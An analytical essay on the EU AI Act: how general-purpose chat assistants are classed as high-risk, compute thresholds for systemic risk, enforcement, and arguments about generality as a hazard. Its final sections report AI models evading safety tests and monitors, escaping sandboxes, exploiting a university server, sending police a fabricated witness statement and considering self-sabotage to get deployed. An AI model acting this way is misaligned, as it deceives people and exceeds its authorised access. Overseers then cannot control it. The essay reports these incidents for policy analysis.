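In the white paper, OpenAI said it would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one who used it to suggest text for a job advert. It agreed that a system on which an employer mainly relies for hiring decisions should be high-risk. The company therefore did not dispute that ranking applicants is a dangerous use, only who should be responsible for it.

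*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) includes the white paper and Commission records that Time obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees had raised the same worry with Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. OpenAI also opposed an amendment from two parliamentary committees that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that people could mistake for human writing. Parliament dropped that amendment, and its version of the Act contained no statement that general-purpose systems are inherently high-risk. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI had got what it asked for.

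They did, but the documents cannot show that OpenAI's lobbying was the reason. Microsoft and Google, which had far larger lobbying operations, had argued for the same division of responsibility, and the Council's first amendments already included the "no purpose" view before OpenAI's staff went to Brussels.

### The experts' brief, Parliament and the final Act

After ChatGPT became famous, supporters of regulating general-purpose AI organized too. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) describes an April 2023 policy brief from researchers including Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, with more than 50 signatories. Their main argument was that harm originates with the original developer, who chooses the training data and design, while companies further down the chain inherit flaws they cannot see or repair. The signatories therefore wanted rules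 for the development stage, and they warned that well-funded developers would use the standard legal disclaimer as a loophole to pass all responsibility to customers.

Muller found only a few elements of the high-risk requirements that a developer would struggle to meet because it did not know how customers would use the system. Several others, such as logging, could be built in only by the developer. She proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if a high-risk use was reasonably foreseeable. She admitted that this could require every general-purpose system to comply, even one used for something harmless, but she thought the gain in quality would be worth it. Many of the people who later argued over the Commission's draft would have recognized both the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" and the worry that it could cover every general-purpose system.

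Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, placed a smaller set of duties on developers of "foundation models", the large models underneath products like ChatGPT. These duties included assessing risks, preventing the generation of illegal content and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. In the final negotiations, a compromise paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU distinguished models from systems. It proposed special rules for models and a plan to bring general-purpose systems into line with the risk-based approach.

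The 2024 Act follows that division. *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* explains that Chapter V of the Act covers only general-purpose models, with additional duties for those that pose systemic risk, while general-purpose systems fall under the same risk classes as any other system. Article 6 therefore determines whether a chat assistant is high-risk. The Act dropped both the Council's rule that "intended purpose" means possible use and its exemption for providers who excluded high-risk uses.

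Article 25 now deals with what happens further down the chain. A deployer or other third party can become the provider in three ways:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

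The third way expressly includes general-purpose systems. On its face, this returns to the Council's first idea, that whoever gives the system a dangerous purpose is responsible for it. But the third way applies only if the system was not already high-risk, and the Act does not specify when an assistant sold for every purpose is already high-risk.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission answered that question in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. The reasoning goes in steps.

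1. Take everything the provider has published or agreed about the system: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation.
2. Check whether this material presents the system as broadly applicable across contexts and functions.
3. If so, check whether the material *consistently* limits the system's application or excludes high-risk uses.
4. If it does not, the system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk. This holds "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
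5. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all materials.

DLA Piper reads this as a presumption that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and coherently excludes them. The firm thinks this may be difficult, since many providers explicitly advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. A company that publishes a case study about faster candidate screening, for example, would struggle to claim that it did not intend its system for that use.

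The phrase "in particular" could introduce the clearest examples of a wider rule, or it could imply that only foreseeable uses count. The difference hardly matters for a leading chat assistant, because most of the office uses in Annex III are both feasible and easy to foresee. It would matter for a weak or specialized system whose provider had advertised it carelessly.

### Whether the draft turns purpose into capability

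BSA's *Draft Guidelines ... Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (September 2026) argues that paragraph 12 replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability. A general-purpose system can serve many purposes, and no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. If failing to prevent such uses makes a system high-risk, practically every general-purpose system is high-risk and the distinction between the two categories disappears.

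Suppose a company sells two products built on the same model, one advertised for any use and the other as a cooking assistant whose documents all confine it to recipes and meal plans. The cooking assistant could probably still rank job applicants if prompted, so a capability test would class both products as high-risk. Paragraph 12 classes only the first as high-risk. Taken literally, BSA's description is therefore wrong, and so is the premise about technical prevention. The provider has to limit or exclude uses consistently in its materials, but it does not have to make them impossible.

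BSA's objection to the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is stronger. The Act has a separate concept of reasonably foreseeable *misuse*, and the Commission itself notes, two paragraphs earlier, that such misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition. A use therefore cannot fall within the intended purpose just because it is foreseeable. The Commission could reply that the provider's all-purpose advertising brings the use within that purpose and that foreseeability only confirms this. That reading is defensible, since the definition counts promotional materials as evidence. But the Act also refers to the "specific context and conditions of use", and "good for everything" specifies very little, so a court could accept either argument.

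In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, replies to industry that providers can limit their systems and already do. ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for making bombs although its training data surely contained them, so OpenAI evidently knows how to block a capability. On this view, a provider can comply with the Act's high-risk duties for the high-risk uses, treat the whole product as high-risk, or sell a version that actually blocks those uses. It may not sell a product that can be used for anything and ignore those duties.

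The reply answers BSA's claim that the category collapses, because paragraph 12 does leave a way out. But the bomb example is weaker than it seems, because hardly any ordinary work requires bomb-making instructions, so refusing to give them barely affects customers. Even those refusals sometimes fail. Perrigo noted in 2023 that researchers had coaxed ChatGPT past its safety filters. Ranking applicants, by contrast, looks much like ordinary work. A recruiter may legitimately ask an assistant to put CVs into a table, then to summarize each one, then to say which mention a forklift licence, and somewhere in that conversation the assistant starts to select people. A provider can easily forbid selection, but neither side has given evidence on whether it is technically possible to block selection without also blocking harmless help with CVs.

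This may not matter much for classification, because the draft concerns what the provider says, but it matters more for whether the rule protects anyone. A provider could exclude all eight areas of Annex III in clear and consistent language and remove the recruitment examples from its website without changing what the assistant can do. If its marketing stopped promoting those uses, the provider would seem to satisfy paragraph 12. OpenAI's 2022 proposal was stricter, since it would also have required providers to assess misuse periodically and take measures against it. However, "reasonably foreseeable" avoids the flaw that OpenAI had found in the Council's draft, because a use can be foreseeable even if the provider refuses to consider it.

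BSA's requests changed between its two papers. In July it asked the Commission to count acceptable-use policies and contract terms as real limits, to give examples of limits that suffice, and to adopt a flat rule that an assistant is not high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as not designed for specific high-risk uses. In September it asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. That would remove the reference to capability but leave the preceding sentence, which already makes a broadly presented system high-risk if nobody has excluded the high-risk uses. The request for examples seems more useful, because a small provider cannot currently learn from paragraph 12 how many documents it has to amend or whether one careless demonstration video would undo those changes.

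BSA also argues that Article 25 already makes customers responsible when they change a system's purpose. But Article 25 passes responsibility to a customer who turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. BSA's argument therefore assumes that the assistant's original purpose did not include recruitment, which is the point in dispute. If it did, an employer who recruits with the assistant has not changed its purpose.

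### An employer ranks applicants with a chat assistant

Suppose a developer sells a chat assistant for "any office task", under terms of service that do not mention recruitment. A furniture company receives 300 applications for a job, and its personnel manager asks the assistant to rank the CVs, then interviews the top ten. The ranking strongly influences who gets the job, so no exemption in Article 6(3) is likely to apply. The four texts treat the company and the developer quite differently.

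| Text | Is the assistant high-risk as sold? | Who is the provider of the high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | No, since the developer did not specifically intend it for recruitment | Unclear: perhaps the employer, perhaps nobody |
| Council text, 2022 | Treated much like one, because it may be used for recruitment | Probably the employer, while the developer has to meet adapted high-risk requirements for the assistant |
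| Final Act, 2024, on the "no purpose" reading | No | The employer, because it changed the purpose (Article 25) |
| Draft guidelines, 2026 | Yes | The developer; the employer is a deployer |

The 2021 proposal listed screening job applications as a high-risk use. But the classification depended on the use the provider intended, and the developer had not intended any use that specific. The furniture company might count as the provider if it had built a ranking tool on top of the assistant and put the tool into service. The proposal had no rule for a manager who simply pastes CVs into a chat window.

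Under the Council's text, our developer would have had to meet whatever adapted requirements the Commission eventually set, because it had not excluded recruitment. It would have been exempt if its instructions had excluded all high-risk uses, unless it had sufficient reason to expect that customers would rank applicants anyway. The Council also added Article 23a, a forerunner of Article 25, to set out when others in the supply chain take over a provider's responsibilities. This would likely have applied to a company that turned a general assistant into a tool for selecting applicants.

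The third row is roughly how industry reads the Act today. BSA argued in a July paper that *any* high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer changes its purpose and makes the customer the provider. The furniture company would then need technical documentation for a model whose internals it has never seen, and logs that only the developer could have built in. The experts' brief and Muller had warned about this outcome. The company might not know that it had become a provider. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organization, asked the Commission to specify when deployers become providers, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, in which it will presumably have to say whether a single prompt can change a system's purpose.

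The draft guidelines move the burden to the developer, who knows the model but not the vacancy, the applicants or what the manager did with the ranking. BSA objects that the developer cannot see such uses. This is only partly true when the product is sold through the developer's own servers. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its interface let it review customers and detect repeated abuse. The furniture company keeps a deployer's duties, which suit its position better because it can ensure that someone reads the CVs the assistant ranked low.

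Under the draft, the answer can depend on how the developer presents the assistant, even when the assistant and the ranking it produces are identical. If the developer clearly excludes recruitment in every document and the manager uses the assistant for it anyway, the assistant is not high-risk as sold, and the furniture company probably becomes the provider through Article 25. If the terms exclude recruitment but the developer's website shows a happy recruiter with a ranked list of candidates, the exclusion fails and the developer is the provider.

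This is also why paragraph 12 does not state that generality alone is enough for high-risk status. Generality creates a presumption of high risk, which the provider can confirm or rebut by how it presents the system. Developers may well respond by listing more forbidden uses, which would shift responsibility back to employers, even though most of them will not have read the list.

### When the duties apply

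None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Less than two weeks before the first date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules to **2 December 2027** for Annex III uses, including recruitment, and to **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products.

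The rules generally apply to a system placed on the market before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly, although FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The draft guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, and BSA asked the Commission to move it to December 2027 to match the postponement. This concession may help little with chat assistants, because their developers replace the underlying model several times a year. Providers will want to know whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

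The guidelines were due in February 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by late November, so paragraph 12 may still change. Even a final version will not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

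## Systemic risk as a separate category for powerful models

The EU AI Act also regulates the model inside a chat assistant. It classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if the model's capability and reach are great enough. The developer then takes on extra duties, which are the same whether customers use the model to sort CVs or to plan dinner.

### General models and systemic risk

In the European Commission's text of the definitions, a general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality". The provider of any such model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. European law imposes these duties on the basis of generality alone, but they are much lighter than the duties on high-risk systems.

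A systemic risk must meet three conditions. First, it must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Second, it must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Third, it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

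If a leading model can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus, the same ability could appear in hundreds of products that run on it. A biased formula in one bank's lending spreadsheet may also ruin people's lives, but it needs no advanced model and is used only at that bank.

Because "most advanced" is a relative standard, the level of capability that counts as high-impact rises as the best models improve, without any change to the law.

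### How a model gets the status

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways to classify a model as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are supposed to establish with suitable tools and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

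For designation, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
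- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

A model trained with fairly little compute could therefore qualify because of its reach, if much of the economy depends on it. But this legal category covers only *general-purpose* models, so a program that did nothing except design toxins would fall outside it, however dangerous it was.

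Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that its model will meet it. In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a developer might show that a long training run produced a mediocre model. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

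### Working out the compute

The usual estimate for the compute in a training run is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, often whole words or parts of words. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations per parameter.

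Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is about this size. The training run would pass the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through. The two-week notification period could start even earlier, because a developer that has settled on these numbers already knows the total.

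The formula counts only the parameters used for each token. Many models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. If our model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, training it on the same data would take only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

### Why compute is only a proxy

Recital 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. Training compute has become a worse approximation since the legislators chose it.

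One reason is that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A 2026 model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP could then match a 2024 model that took 3.6 × 10^25. The presumption would cover only the 2024 model, although both can do the same things.

At the same time, developers are using more compute for training, so the threshold catches models far from the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months and called it a threshold from 2023. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note had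 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, while giving the systemic-risk criteria lower priority. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Raising the threshold would exempt older and weaker models, but it would also exempt more efficient ones, so no single threshold fixes both problems. If the threshold stays where it is, many providers could argue that their models are far behind the best, and an exception meant for unusual cases would become routine.

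A different problem is that the recital covers the compute used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but not the compute the model uses to reason at run time, when it works on a customer's problem. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it reasoned for longer or kept its earlier reasoning, although its training compute was the same each time.

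Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one. If our 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, the writing takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes another 6 × 10^22, so the total is less than a tenth of the threshold. The recital does not mention the far larger amount of compute used to train the large model. The small model will probably be weaker overall, though it may pick up a particular dangerous skill. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did, but that does not by itself put the small model in the systemic-risk category.

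The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and memory). The power to designate models exists for such cases and is a sensible backstop, but officials have to notice the model first.

The advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Capabilities take months to test, and the result depends on the testing method, as Astra's scores under different harnesses showed. A compute threshold seems reasonable for deciding which models to examine first, but it is a poor way to judge which ones are dangerous.

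### The added duties and the Code of Practice

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, on top of those for all general-purpose models:

1. Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.
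3. Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks and theft.

The Act leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drew up. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to examine at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code mentions self-improvement and the autonomous creation of better AI as possible sources of this risk, which is the closest these rules come to describing an intelligence explosion.

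Signatories to the Code have to imagine how each risk could lead to harm, test the model, and compare the results with limits they set in advance. They should release the model only if every risk is acceptable. However, each company chooses its own limits, so two companies can follow the Code and accept quite different dangers. Setting the limits in advance mainly prevents a company from lowering its standards when a launch is near.

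The Code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Companies have to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how. Formal European standards would go further than the Code, because a provider that met them would be legally presumed to comply, but the European Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

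### Neither AGI nor a singularity is a legal trigger

None of these rules depends on whether a model is an AGI. OpenAI gained no new duty under Article 51 when its president suggested that AGI had arrived. GPT-4 was far from AGI by the psychometric definition, yet the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk.

An AGI could also fall below the threshold. A system that learned as efficiently as Chollet's definition requires might need less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the presumption would not apply to it. The Commission would have to recognize its capabilities in some other way.

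Another gap is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that built an AGI and used it only to design better AI could argue that Chapter V did not yet apply. The Commission could answer that the duty to assess risks also covers development, but this duty falls on providers of models that already count as general-purpose. The gap matters for arguments about a singularity because recursive self-improvement might begin inside a company long before it has a product to sell.

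Chapter V does not use the term "singularity" either. A regulator could not use the singularity as a trigger, because by most definitions a notification sent within two weeks of it would come too late.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Chapter V has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and issue fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address threats to fundamental rights as well as the Code's four main risks.

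In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and he had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to 29 August. One set went to some of the most advanced developers and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead says the replies from more than 30 companies,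 some of them Chinese, concerned safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is hard to say which account is right. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

The Commission's tone hardened after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. A recall would be fairly simple for a model that runs on its provider's servers, but much harder for one that people can download, since their copies would remain.

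Outsiders can help the Commission find infringements. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on someone else's model complain about its provider, and whistleblowers have a separate tool. The Commission has also consulted on procedural rules for model evaluations and fines. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, these rules cover how the Commission selects independent experts. The enforcement steps reported so far are requests and warnings, so nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will apply Article 55.

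### Frontier-model laws outside the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models (models designed for general output) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from specified causes, such as the model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

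SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the risks of using frontier models internally, so it addresses an AGI that stays in the laboratory more directly than the EU Act does. But California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to bring it close to SB 53, takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same compute threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has two tracks, like the EU's AI Act. It regulates "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and separately imposes safety duties on systems above a compute threshold. The implementing decree sets that threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds other criteria.

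| Law | Rules based on compute or capability | Rules based on use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Annex III uses and regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26, with extra duties for large developers | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26, for large developers | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At 10^26, with other criteria | "High-impact" areas |

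The EU presumption would apply to our 400-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model would fall below the other three thresholds. To reach 10^26 FLOP, it would need about 42 trillion training tokens, almost three times as many as in our example.

### One product under both EU tracks

Suppose the developer of this model uses it in a chat assistant and advertises the assistant for any office task, including recruitment. The furniture company from the earlier example then uses the assistant to rank its 300 applicants. The developer has two sets of duties for what its customers see as one product.

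| | The model | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What determines its status | Capability, with compute as a proxy, or reach | Intended purpose |
| Status | Systemic risk, by presumption | High-risk, under the Commission's draft guidelines |
| Typical dangers to test for | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Biased or inaccurate rankings, poor human oversight |
| When the duties apply | Already | From December 2027 |

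Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another postponement of the high-risk rules, because legislators chose fixed dates. The developer already has to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but until December 2027 the high-risk rules do not require it to test whether the assistant ranks women below equally qualified men.

The duties divide differently if a start-up buys access to the model and sells a recruitment tool built on it. The start-up is then the provider of the high-risk system, and the developer remains responsible for the model. According to Mondaq, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models and the systems that the same company builds on them, while national authorities generally oversee other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise the model and the developer's own assistant, and a national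 authority would supervise the start-up's tool.

The developer could avoid one classification and still be subject to the other. If it excluded recruitment from every document and advertisement, the assistant might not be classed as high-risk, but the model would still be classed as having systemic risk. If it instead persuaded the Commission that the model was now far less capable than the most advanced models, the duties under Article 55 would no longer apply, but an assistant advertised for ranking applicants would still be high-risk.

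## Arguments for and against treating generality as a hazard

No EU rule goes as far as claim 1, which would impose strict duties on a system because it is general, whatever people use it for. The case for going that far has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A general system has uses that its developer cannot list.
2. So nobody can test all its failures and misuses before release.
3. A flaw in a general model spreads to every product built on it.
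4. A system that is autonomous as well as broad can pursue a goal by routes nobody foresaw.
5. The duties should therefore begin before anyone has settled on a use.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of the evidence on these premises, with the help of more than 100 experts. It makes no policy recommendations, so deriving claim 1 from its findings requires an extra step. It covers only research from before December 2025, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026.

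### Uses nobody can list and tests nobody can finish

Both sides accept that a general system has more uses than its developer can list. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and they keep finding new uses for them. But knife makers can't list every use of a kitchen knife either, and they don't need a licence. The hazard depends on whether the unlisted uses include dangerous ones that the maker would not recognize in advance. A knife can be used to hurt someone in only a few familiar ways, while a system that writes code and explains virology can be used to do harm in many unfamiliar ones.

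Testing has a statistical limit. Suppose a developer puts an assistant through 3,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, because the usual 95 per cent upper bound after *n* clean trials is roughly 3/*n*. At ten million conversations a day, that rate would produce 10,000 dangerous answers daily. More tests lower the bound, but only if the test conversations resemble the real ones, and nobody can draw a representative sample of uses that customers haven't thought of yet.

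Bengio and colleagues describe several ways in which a model's test results can fail to predict its behavior in real use. Users could get past safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. During a dangerous-capability evaluation, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included the line "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

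In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse because their tests could neither establish nor rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Google DeepMind added protections after one of its models triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. Developers had reason to worry, since OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. It is less clear whether such skill brings a novice any closer to a working weapon. In one study, models without safeguards gave substantial help beyond internet access alone on tasks that stood in for the real steps. Earlier studies, often with few participants, found little or no effect.

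This is good evidence for the premise about testing, but it doesn't show that generality in particular is the problem. The companies reacted to one specific ability, and narrow systems also fail in ways that testers miss. An image classifier, for example, may go wrong when the background lighting changes. Unlike with a general system, though, an inspector who knows the classifier's job can say which conditions the tests covered and which they left out.

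### One flaw in many products

A small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, now run applications in health care, finance and education. Suppose twelve firms sell hospitals triage software built on the same model, and that model underrates chest pain in women. Every hospital using the software would make the same mistake at the same time, and checking with a rival product would not catch it. Switching to a different model may not help much. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses.

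However, this danger comes from wide reach, which a narrow component can also have. Log4j, software that only records events in other programs, was in so many products that a single flaw in it caused a worldwide emergency in December 2021. Conversely, a general model with one customer doesn't spread its flaws to anyone else. Generality makes wide reach likely, since a model that can do many jobs attracts many buyers, but a regulator worried about reach could count the users, as the EU already does for systemic risk.

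A developer can also fix a shared model in one place, although a change can disrupt the products that depend on it and won't reach downloaded copies.

### Agents that take unforeseen routes

An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running code or filling in forms, with limited human supervision. Developers cannot fully control what goal an agent learns. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still find its way around, but it went past the coin to the old location because it had learned the wrong goal.

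Other researchers told language models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. That instruction encourages harmful behavior, so the result shows what models can do when given such an instruction more than what they normally do.

Real cases followed in 2026. In July, roughly 700 OpenAI agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The agents had been working on a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that should have been isolated. They used an internal software registry as a message board, looked for ways out, and eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers. OpenAI later told more than 100 organizations that its models may have affected their systems. Google, Meta and Anthropic also admitted that their models had entered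 real systems during tests, but blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) that researchers in the UK counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Their cyber tests were permissive and involved real outside systems. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, treats the same evaluation as a sign of a growing control problem.

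Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October 2026 is harder to dismiss as agents naturally hacking in a hacking test, because some of the tasks had nothing to do with security. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes how Claude Mythos Preview tried a public tool on a university's website while working on a scientific analysis. When the tool returned an error, the model found a weakness in the site and did its calculations on the university's server. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police tip line an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder. A filter marked the message as spam, so the investigators never saw it.

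The university case is the best evidence that breadth itself can be dangerous. A program limited to science would have stopped at the error message, whereas this model was also able to break into a server. But its breadth did damage only because it could act by itself and had an internet connection. The false police tip required little breadth, since a badly configured form-filling program could have sent it.

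Anthropic rated the real-world effects as minor but suspended internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked. We can infer little from these cases about how often agents misbehave, because we don't know how many runs passed without incident. The cases are also far less serious than a permanent loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues judged to be beyond the systems of late 2025.

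### From the premises to early duties

Some precautions are possible only before a model is released. For instance, a developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns much about biological threats, but a hospital that buys the finished model cannot. This is a strong reason to give developers duties before anyone has decided how the model will be used.

The argument is a weaker reason to call every general system high-risk. A model with filtered training data may be just as general as before and much less dangerous, so generality cannot be what made the original dangerous. The premises also don't specify which duties should come early. Someone who accepts all four could think that testing and incident reports for the underlying model are enough, without a full conformity check on every assistant that runs on it.

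Deciding when to regulate is difficult in any case, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Supporters of claim 1 worry more about waiting, especially for downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

### Does harm lie in the use?

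Critics of claim 1 usually begin by arguing that a model causes harm only when someone, such as a recruiter, a fraudster or a hospital, uses it, so the law should regulate those uses. This view resembles how disaster researchers analyze risk. They divide it into the hazard (such as an earthquake), people's exposure to it, and their vulnerability. An earthquake in an empty desert is a large hazard but poses little risk, because nobody is exposed. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to AI, including general-purpose systems.

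Yet governments also control some hazards before anyone is exposed. The law restricts who may store explosives, even though a stored explosive harms nobody, because it is too late to intervene once someone uses them. A downloadable model that contains dangerous knowledge is similar.

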